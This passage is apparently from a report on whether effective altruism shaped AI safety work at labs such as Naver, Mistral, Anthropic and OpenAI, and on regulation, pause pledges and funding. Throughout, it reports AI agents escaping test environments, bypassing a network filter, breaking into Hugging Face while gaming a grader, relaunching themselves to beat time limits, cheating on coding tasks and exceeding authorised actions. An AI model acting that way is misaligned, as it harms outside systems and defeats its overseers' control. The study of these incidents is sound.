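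In April 2024 more than a thousand people tried to provoke bad answers from models by Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. They held about 20,000 conversations, according to Naver. The event was a kind of outside evaluation for Upstage, but only one of the seven categories tested, cyberattacks, is a standard subject of frontier testing. The others were human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, discrimination, illegal content and jailbreaking.

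### How Naver dropped loss of control

Naver replaced its framework in July 2026. The new one, Naver (2026), has nine risk categories, combining three groups (users, the public and the businesses around its AI services) with three things to protect (physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). It no longer includes loss of control or the three-month review schedule. About eight quarterly reviews had fallen due by then, but the new document reports no results from them.

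Naver presents this as progress, with AI safety "moving beyond theoretical discussion" to the problems of real services. According to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026), Song Dae-seop, Naver's head of AI safety policy, gave the practical reason that making one model safe is no longer enough when a service for tens of millions of people combines several. Some of those models come from other companies, and Naver has less reason to study the inner dangers of a model it did not train.

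Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also led Naver to assess a service before launch if it could seriously affect people in a field that the Act treats as "high-impact". This is the clearest case of a law changing one of these laboratories' practices, and it pushed Naver towards product safety. The Act has separate duties for very large models, but they apply only from 10²⁶ training operations, far more than any known Korean model has used. Naver also lists South Korea's AI Safety Institute as a partner, but does not say that the institute changed any of Naver's tests.

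Naver remained interested in safety more generally, opening a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board kept the final say on safety questions that it had under the 2024 framework. But the timing of the change suggests that Naver's interest in loss of control followed government and business priorities. It took up the subject, in terms close to those of Western laboratories, when governments were discussing it in Seoul, and dropped it when its own business and Korean law gave it reasons to focus on other things. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also weakened their promises, but they still test for loss of control, perhaps because they employ people who would care about it regardless of what governments were discussing.

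### What Mistral published about Large 4

Mistral is a better test than Naver because it builds much more capable models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, worked at DeepMind, which had an AGI safety team, before he co-founded Mistral in 2023. Yet when American executives warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he dismissed such arguments as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*.

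Davies (2025) reports that an American security company tested two of Mistral's earlier models and got them to suggest ways to persuade a child to meet for sex and ways to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. If the VX advice was sound, giving it would be a failure of frontier safety as well as product safety. In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images for unsafe content.

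Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the model's weights at the end of the month. Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* reproduces both announcements, which include several safety results:

- Large 4 resisted 97.1 per cent of attacks in a test of the security of AI agents, up from 93.3 per cent for the preview.
- It refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models.
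- It scored 1.691 out of 2 on a test of how responsibly a model treats its users.

Neither announcement mentions tests for biological or chemical weapons, deception or loss of control, though Mistral has promised a technical report that may include more detail. Mistral publishes little on other subjects too. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and energy use. If Mistral doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't run the test than the same omission by Anthropic would be.

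Mistral took hacking more seriously. Before releasing the weights, it had security companies and unnamed state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. It apparently arranged this outside evaluation of a dangerous capability without METR or Apollo. It also monitored how people used the preview and saw "a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks". In the same announcement that released the weights, Mistral said it was changing its guardrails. It can keep updating the version it runs itself, but not the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can train the refusals out.

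Mistral has a commercial reason to restrict its model less than its American competitors do. In one independent test, models had to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 because they declined the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Mistral advertises this to companies that want to run security work under their own policies. Those companies may have good reasons, but it leaves Mistral with less control over misuse.

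### Is it distance from the frontier?

Mistral and DeepSeek are the closest match in capability. On the general index that Tom's Hardware cites, Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 38, and two DeepSeek models scored 36 and 39. Both companies have very low safety grades, and neither has a known EA presence. Z.ai scored 45 for capability and has a somewhat better safety grade. The comparison is imperfect because the safety grades use evidence up to June 2026 and these models came out later. Still, a French company and a Chinese company with similar models seem to do similarly little frontier safety work, which counts against explanations that apply only to China, such as censorship or deference to the state. The comparison can't show whether the cause is a lack of EA or distance from the frontier, because both apply to Mistral and DeepSeek.

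A company behind the frontier has two reasons to do less safety work. Its models may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it can point out that stronger models have been on sale for months without causing one. The first reason holds for NTT and Aleph Alpha but not for Mistral. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, when its best model was Claude 2, which was far less capable than Mistral's Large 4. Judged by absolute capability alone, Mistral would have had reason to worry some time ago.

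The second reason is harder to dismiss, because Mistral in 2026, unlike Anthropic in 2023, is not near the frontier. But it holds only if the stronger models are available for the same uses. When the leading models refuse to reproduce a software flaw and Large 4 does it, the absence of a disaster caused by Astra is weak evidence of what people might do with Large 4.

Some companies well behind the frontier have written detailed frameworks. Magic, a small Californian start-up that works on coding models, included conditions for halting development. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, included such conditions, a testing schedule and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities, according to METR. Abu Dhabi is not a major centre of effective altruism, but METR advised G42. Writing a framework evidently does not require a frontier model or a local EA community, though contact with people who have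 thought about one seems to help.

Tight budgets are a plausible explanation for Upstage and Aleph Alpha, but a poor one for Samsung, one of the world's largest electronics companies, or for Mistral, which raised 3 billion euros in its latest funding round. Mistral's hurry to catch up probably matters more. It released a preview of Large 4 while still training the model, trained it for another three weeks and then published the weights. Each week of training improved the scores Mistral could show customers, but a month spent looking for deception might only have delayed the release.

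Laboratories without EA ties run into loss of control as their systems improve. In 2024 Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own experiments, had written code to relaunch itself and had tried to extend a time limit instead of making its program faster. Sakana recommended running such systems in isolation. Two years later, according to Cybernews, Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and stopped it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked outsiders to find out why, but neither Sakana nor Mistral is known to have done the same for its own system.

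## Commercial, legal and reputational reasons for safety work

Naver and Mistral did most of the safety work that their customers or governments had reason to want, and little else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same incentives from customers and governments, which explain a large part of what they publish on safety. They explain research on deception much less well, at least before models began to misbehave in ways that customers would notice.

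### What the incentives predict

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to work out which safety research companies would do for their own reasons. They wrote it at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of an EA research organisation. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. They then considered three incentives:

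- **Reputation:** a company known for safety finds it easier to attract customers and staff, and an accident can embarrass it. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users.
- **Regulation:** some research helps a company comply with the law. European privacy law, for example, gives people a right to have their data erased, which is a reason to study how to make a model forget things.
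- **Usefulness:** some safety techniques also make a better product.

| Topic | Papers | Main incentive or obstacle | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | Stays large |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts researchers, may help in designing models | Stays large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 (13%) | Opens up uses where mistakes are costly | Stays large |
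| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Regulators increasingly ask for them | Stays large |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Limits on agents may make them less useful | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Fewer false answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 (3%) | No use in current products | Neglected |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Privacy law | Some growth |
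| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Bad publicity, legal liability | Neglected |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Hard to say who is to blame | Neglected |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 0 | Little publicity value | Some growth |

Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem, much as biologists study mice. Commercial, legal and reputational incentives all discourage this research. Headlines about a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could encourage new regulation. If a company knows from its own experiments that its products might be unsafe, a court is more likely to find it negligent after an accident. The models are also usually too simple to teach the company much about improving its products.

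Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, which is a large gap for assessing EA's influence. They noted that concern about large-scale risks had helped to motivate the founding of all three companies. Because every company in the sample shares this history, the study can't separate the effect of incentives from the effect of beliefs. But beliefs are a natural explanation when a company does research that its incentives discourage. Delaney and colleagues suggest this explanation for interpretability, where Anthropic wrote most of the papers.

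### Human feedback as a product technique

Training AI on human feedback is the clearest case of safety research that turned out to be profitable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected the technique to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

It is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, but much easier to tell which of two attempts went better. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a way to train AI using such comparisons. People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one. A separate program learned to predict their choices by scoring each clip. If two clips score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).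 With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73 per cent. The robot practised getting high scores while people continued to compare new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had already had the basic idea. Their method followed papers from 2012 and 2014 that had used it on much simpler problems, and they took their way of asking for feedback largely from another 2012 paper. This earlier work was ordinary academic research with no known link to EA. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers added scale, which makes it more likely that somebody else would eventually have done the same.

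The technique became a product at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI then trained the model to produce answers that they would rank highly. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the largest new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the information in the request, the new models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3, but they were no less biased. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, but any company selling a chatbot would have wanted these improvements.

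It is less clear whether another company would have produced them soon. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano maintains that somebody was certain to do it sooner or later. He thinks John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. A critic replies that no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up anything comparable in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic adds that Schulman also cared about safety.

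The Bing chatbot is some evidence for both sides. The critic calls it "economically unviable", relying on someone else's guess that Microsoft had trained it only on examples of good conversations. If the guess is right, training with human feedback made a big commercial difference in 2023, but Microsoft would also have had an excellent reason to develop that training after its chatbot began threatening people. My best reading of the dispute is that human feedback would have been delayed by a year or two, as the timing view predicts.

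Nearly all chatbot developers, including Chinese ones, now train their models with human feedback or a similar technique. The technique spread because it improves products, so a company's use of it isn't evidence that the company worries about catastrophe.

### How the forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues were right about safety by design but largely wrong about model organisms, mainly because of Anthropic. The only model organisms paper they counted came from Anthropic, and they allowed that the company might continue such work against its incentives, which it did. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. OpenAI has also done some work of this kind, including a 2025 study of how training a model on bad advice in one area can make it misbehave in others.

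The neglected topic therefore grew most at the company with the closest EA ties, which supports the view that EA changed the content of safety research. But the incentives also changed when models began to cheat on programming tasks. Delaney and colleagues had similarly expected companies to study power-seeking more if their systems started to seek power.

Companies may also be gaining their own reasons to work on multi-agent safety. One reason to expect them to neglect it was that blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems interact badly. But all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so it was clear whom to blame. OpenAI now has a much stronger reason to study how its agents cooperate.

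Research on making AI safe by design has stayed small. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas like agency mathematically, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 per cent to 60 per cent as chatbots spread. The early percentages are based on few papers, but the direction of the shift is what we would expect from commercial incentives. EA-linked support did not prevent the decline of agent foundations, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, long its main home, also moved away from it. A British government agency was the largest backer of a related approach, AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and committed £59 million.

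AI companies rarely study the harms that people sue them over, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not drive their safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, false answers or copyright. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release.

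Strauss and colleagues argue that companies publish few papers on the harm their products do because they have little business incentive to. This explains the missing papers well, but not why companies published papers on deceptive models, which can be just as embarrassing. The interests of the researchers, many of whom came through EA-linked programmes, better explain those papers.

Counting publications has limits, though. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify publications by title and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because readers pointed out that the count missed many posts on the company's separate alignment blog and that laboratories keep most of their commercially valuable research secret.

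### What the law requires

When Delaney and colleagues wrote, much of the relevant regulation was still to come. Developers of the most capable models now have legal duties in Europe and in several American states.

| Law | Main developers covered | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
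| California's SB 53 | Those with models above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | From January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315.

These laws cover some subjects that companies without EA staff have tended to neglect. The EU's code of practice names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers now have a legal reason to find out whether their models do this, whatever their founders believe.

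The legal reason for safety work is stronger in Europe, where fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

The laws are not fully independent of EA, however. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and those frameworks drew heavily on work by METR and Anthropic. A researcher at GovAI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded, helped draft the EU code as a vice-chair. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the EU Act to cover general-purpose models. In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which Anthropic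 endorsed.

EA-linked groups had allies with other motives. Another co-sponsor of SB 1047, Economic Security California Action, is mostly concerned with economic power. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law, and after ChatGPT's release the Act would have had to cover general-purpose models anyway. Without EA, Europe would very likely still regulate these models, but it is much less certain that its rules would list loss of control as a risk.

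SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safety measures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version without the unconditional promise to pause. It said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

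Competition was the main reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions, and the company said so openly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned the lack of effective regulation. By then, keeping the promise put much more money at risk. Earlier that month, according to Transformer, Anthropic had completed a funding round that valued it at $380 billion.

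Strong EA ties did not prevent this, since Holden Karnofsky, who has such ties, led the rewrite. He has argued for helping companies take more steps that reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics call this motivated reasoning, but someone who judges policies by their consequences could sincerely conclude that a pause by one company would only give the lead to less careful competitors. The commercial and EA arguments support the same policy here, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

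In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that blaming competition leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but none that would interfere much with its business. The new policy does add regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which cost far less than a pause and may reassure customers and regulators.

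Other companies have also retreated from safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, although no law required it to and most of its safety leaders with EA ties had left. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk, to a limited set of customers.

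The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to authorised actions in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

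This is some of the best evidence for the inevitability view. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, and few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. So loss of control is also a product safety problem. OpenAI was also investing in tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which came out before the breach was public, ranked it first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and work with outside testers.

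But OpenAI paused after the damage was done, and some of the people who had prepared for such an accident were EA-linked. Commercial incentives work best against failures that a company can see and others can trace to it. They would do much less to guard against a model that behaved well in every test and waited for a better opportunity to misbehave. A company may still pause after dropping a pledge to do so, as Anthropic did that August by suspending some of its riskier training after its own models had broken into real systems. But its 2023 pledge was meant to make it stop before an accident, when stopping is hardest to justify to investors.

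## Concern about catastrophic risk among scientists outside effective altruism

About fifty years before effective altruism (EA) had a name, scientists were worrying that machines might escape human control. Most of the prominent scientists who warn about this today did not get the concern from effective altruists, though several had met them or read their work. But few of these warnings led to much safety research until someone funded it, and the money often came from EA-linked donors.

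### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that machines can exceed the limits of their designers and may act too quickly for people to understand what is happening in time to stop it. He described programs that learned to beat their own programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he found out that nobody wanted the bottles, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. He concluded that people had to be sure they had given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

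Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote IBM's draughts program, disagreed in a reply in *Science* a few months later, in 1960. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out what people put into it.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a superior successor, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was mostly enthusiastic, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon. By the late 1990s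 he suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be changed to "extinction".

EA and the rationalists inherited these ideas. Tech Policy Press, which criticizes the emphasis on extinction, also traces it to cybernetics. But neither Wiener nor Good started a field, and for the next forty years almost nobody researched how to control such a machine. That gap is some evidence for the founding view, although there was very little to study while computers could barely play chess.

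### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Its first edition, in the mid-1990s, already raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. He began to warn the public in April 2014, in an article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, a few months before Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Russell had some connection to the rationalists. The 2009 edition of the textbook discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's work, and one of the physicists, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn in 2014. But Russell's main argument is Wiener's, and he often quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose.

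Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The grant helps explain why he had a research centre, but it can't explain why he was worried, because his first public warning came two years earlier.

His concern led to one of the centre's early results, that a robot unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth *u* to its owner, but doesn't know *u*. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide. If the owner judges correctly, she will allow the action only when *u* is positive, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. For example, if there is a 60 per cent chance that *u* is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10, acting is worth 2 on average, switching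 off is worth 0 and deferring is worth 6. The robot's reason to defer disappears if it becomes certain of *u*, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

Russell's group had started this line of work before Open Philanthropy's grant. The work built on a method for inferring goals from behaviour, which Russell had proposed in 1998 as ordinary academic research. He also had a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing Elon Musk's money.

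### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio is the clearest case of a scientist whom EA money did not persuade. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research, including $1.6 million for his own group. One of his doctoral students, David Krueger, was already worried about alignment, and Bengio knew Russell's arguments, but none of this led him to warn about catastrophic risk.

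In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. In May he published an essay on how an AI system might go rogue. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but now thought it would probably take 5 to 20 years. He has also said that thinking about his grandson made the arguments harder to ignore. Faster progress seems to have changed his mind, but his concern was not entirely independent of EA, because people close to the movement had helped familiarize him with the arguments beforehand.

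In 2015, *The New Yorker* reported that Geoffrey Hinton told Nick Bostrom he didn't expect the kind of AI Bostrom warned about before 2070. Hinton was already pessimistic about how governments would use AI. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share all of it at once, while people have to explain what they learn in words.

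Bostrom had made the case for concern about catastrophic risk to Hinton in person, but Hinton returned to his work. He later changed his mind because of the technology itself, as the inevitability view predicts. He has no known EA funding.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of more than 350 people who had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Russell, several Chinese scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

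The Center for AI Safety gathered the signatures a month after its grant from Open Philanthropy, so an EA-funded organisation chose the subject and asked hundreds of people to sign. The signatories didn't necessarily take their opinions from EA, and Hinton had resigned from Google four weeks before the signatures were gathered.

In April 2023, 19 current and former leaders of the main American professional association for AI published a letter that stressed the benefits of AI and warned about errors, bias, privacy, jobs and malicious users, but did not mention extinction. The letter suggests that without the Center for AI Safety, computer scientists would probably still have issued joint warnings that year, but might well have warned about other dangers.

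### What AI researchers think

In October 2023, AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, took part. The survey asked some of them what probability they put on future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that people would lose control of AI, the median was 10 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

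AI Impacts is itself linked to EA. Naver's 2024 safety framework defined loss of control in nearly the same words as the AI Impacts survey, and probably took the definition from it. The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem than its sponsor, because people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. More than two-thirds of respondents nonetheless thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

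The survey also asked about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53 per cent of respondents thought one was at least 50 per cent likely. This slightly overstates the result because it includes the 24 per cent who chose "about even chance", an option that covered probabilities as low as 41 per cent.

### The letter and the paper of 2026

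In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, none of whom has known EA ties. Some other signatories work at Mistral, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, although Mistral's chief executive dismisses such fears.

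In akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), made on the day of publication, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. At most 18 worked at other companies. Anthropic is far smaller than Google, so its staff were much more likely to sign than Google's, as we would expect if EA ties matter. But about 600 signatories did not work at Anthropic.

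The letter's signatories agreed on less than one might assume from their number. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. Even this letter was not a spontaneous protest by staff, since two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.

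That September, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors updated Good's argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), which examines what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software. The answer depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough automated researchers to make the next one come faster. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the automated workforce, and progress slows.

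Estimates for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is shaky, because the plausible range for *r* extends below 1 in two of the three areas and the calculation ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026), the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at the laboratories.

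The chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, Jakub Pachocki and Eric Horvitz, signed the paper in a personal capacity, as did Jack Clark of Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Few of the best-known authors owe their careers to EA. But the first author works at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and another works at Forethought, an Oxford research group that William MacAskill helped start. The estimates of *r* come partly from a researcher at Epoch AI, and the figures on the length of tasks AI can complete come from METR. Scientists can reach Good's conclusion without EA, but in 2026 they still relied on EA-linked organisations for much of the data.

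### Yann LeCun's dissent

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out. He thinks large language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence needs. He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines. In his view, they will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving real designs, which they could not have done before the jet engine existed.

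In a 2019 online debate with Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to dominate, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very stupid to build such a robot without safeguards, and that they would correct early mistakes. The two mainly disagree about whether those mistakes will be small enough to learn from.

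The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each of them. OpenAI's agents were trying to trick a grading program and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, which is Russell's point. But Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards, much as LeCun would expect. LeCun's dissent is also a problem for the inevitability view, because he understands the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do, and that understanding did not make him worry.

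### From concern to research

Hinton has put his name to warnings and policy papers but has not built a safety organisation. When he left Google, he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

In November 2023, about half a year after Bengio spoke out, the British government chose him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, so a famous scientist could evidently get government support quickly. His research organisation, LawZero, took longer. It opened in June 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions and explains things without pursuing goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Of these four, only Schmidt Sciences is clearly outside the broad definition of EA-linked. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive and would very likely have found the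 money elsewhere by 2025. Russell would have had a harder time in 2016, when hardly anyone outside EA was paying for this work, although the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity with no particular tie to EA, also supported his centre.

Less famous researchers seldom act on their concern. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2016, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example, but hardly any of those surveyed worked on the problem. If the people who answered the 2023 survey were typical of the roughly 18,500 invited, at least 7,000 of those invited thought the chance of such a disaster was 10 per cent or more. Far fewer people worked full time in AI safety, even two years later. Many of the concerned researchers who did not work on safety may have thought that the danger was distant or that they had nothing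 useful to contribute, but they also had other jobs, and for most of this period very few employers offered jobs in safety.

The people who signed the July letter are in a better position, because their employers have plenty of money and could start building the tools they want. In the letter, they ask the American government to do this instead. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

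## Funders of AI safety outside effective altruism since 2023

Governments and donors without EA ties now put very roughly $150 million a year into AI safety, excluding AI companies' spending on their own teams. That is more than Stephen McAleese's estimate of all philanthropic funding for the field in 2023. So the field would probably survive if every EA-linked donor stopped giving, but it would lose about three-quarters of its funding from outside AI companies. METR could probably carry on, but Redwood, FAR.AI and Epoch would be in serious trouble.

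### A dataset of 323 events

In July 2026 a researcher published a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. Each entry records one event, such as a grant, paper or founding, with a source and the researcher's confidence in it. The researcher drew on funders' announcements, government pages, tax filings and archived websites, and counted research papers separately. The funding data consist of 79 itemised grants totalling $764 million.

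| Period | Itemised grants | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | Almost nothing | None |
| 2014–2019 | $128 million | Open Philanthropy, including $55 million for a Georgetown policy centre and $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2020–2021 | About $59 million | Mostly philanthropists |
| 2022–2023 | $242 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX and the British government |
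| 2024 to mid-2026 | $335 million | Governments above all |

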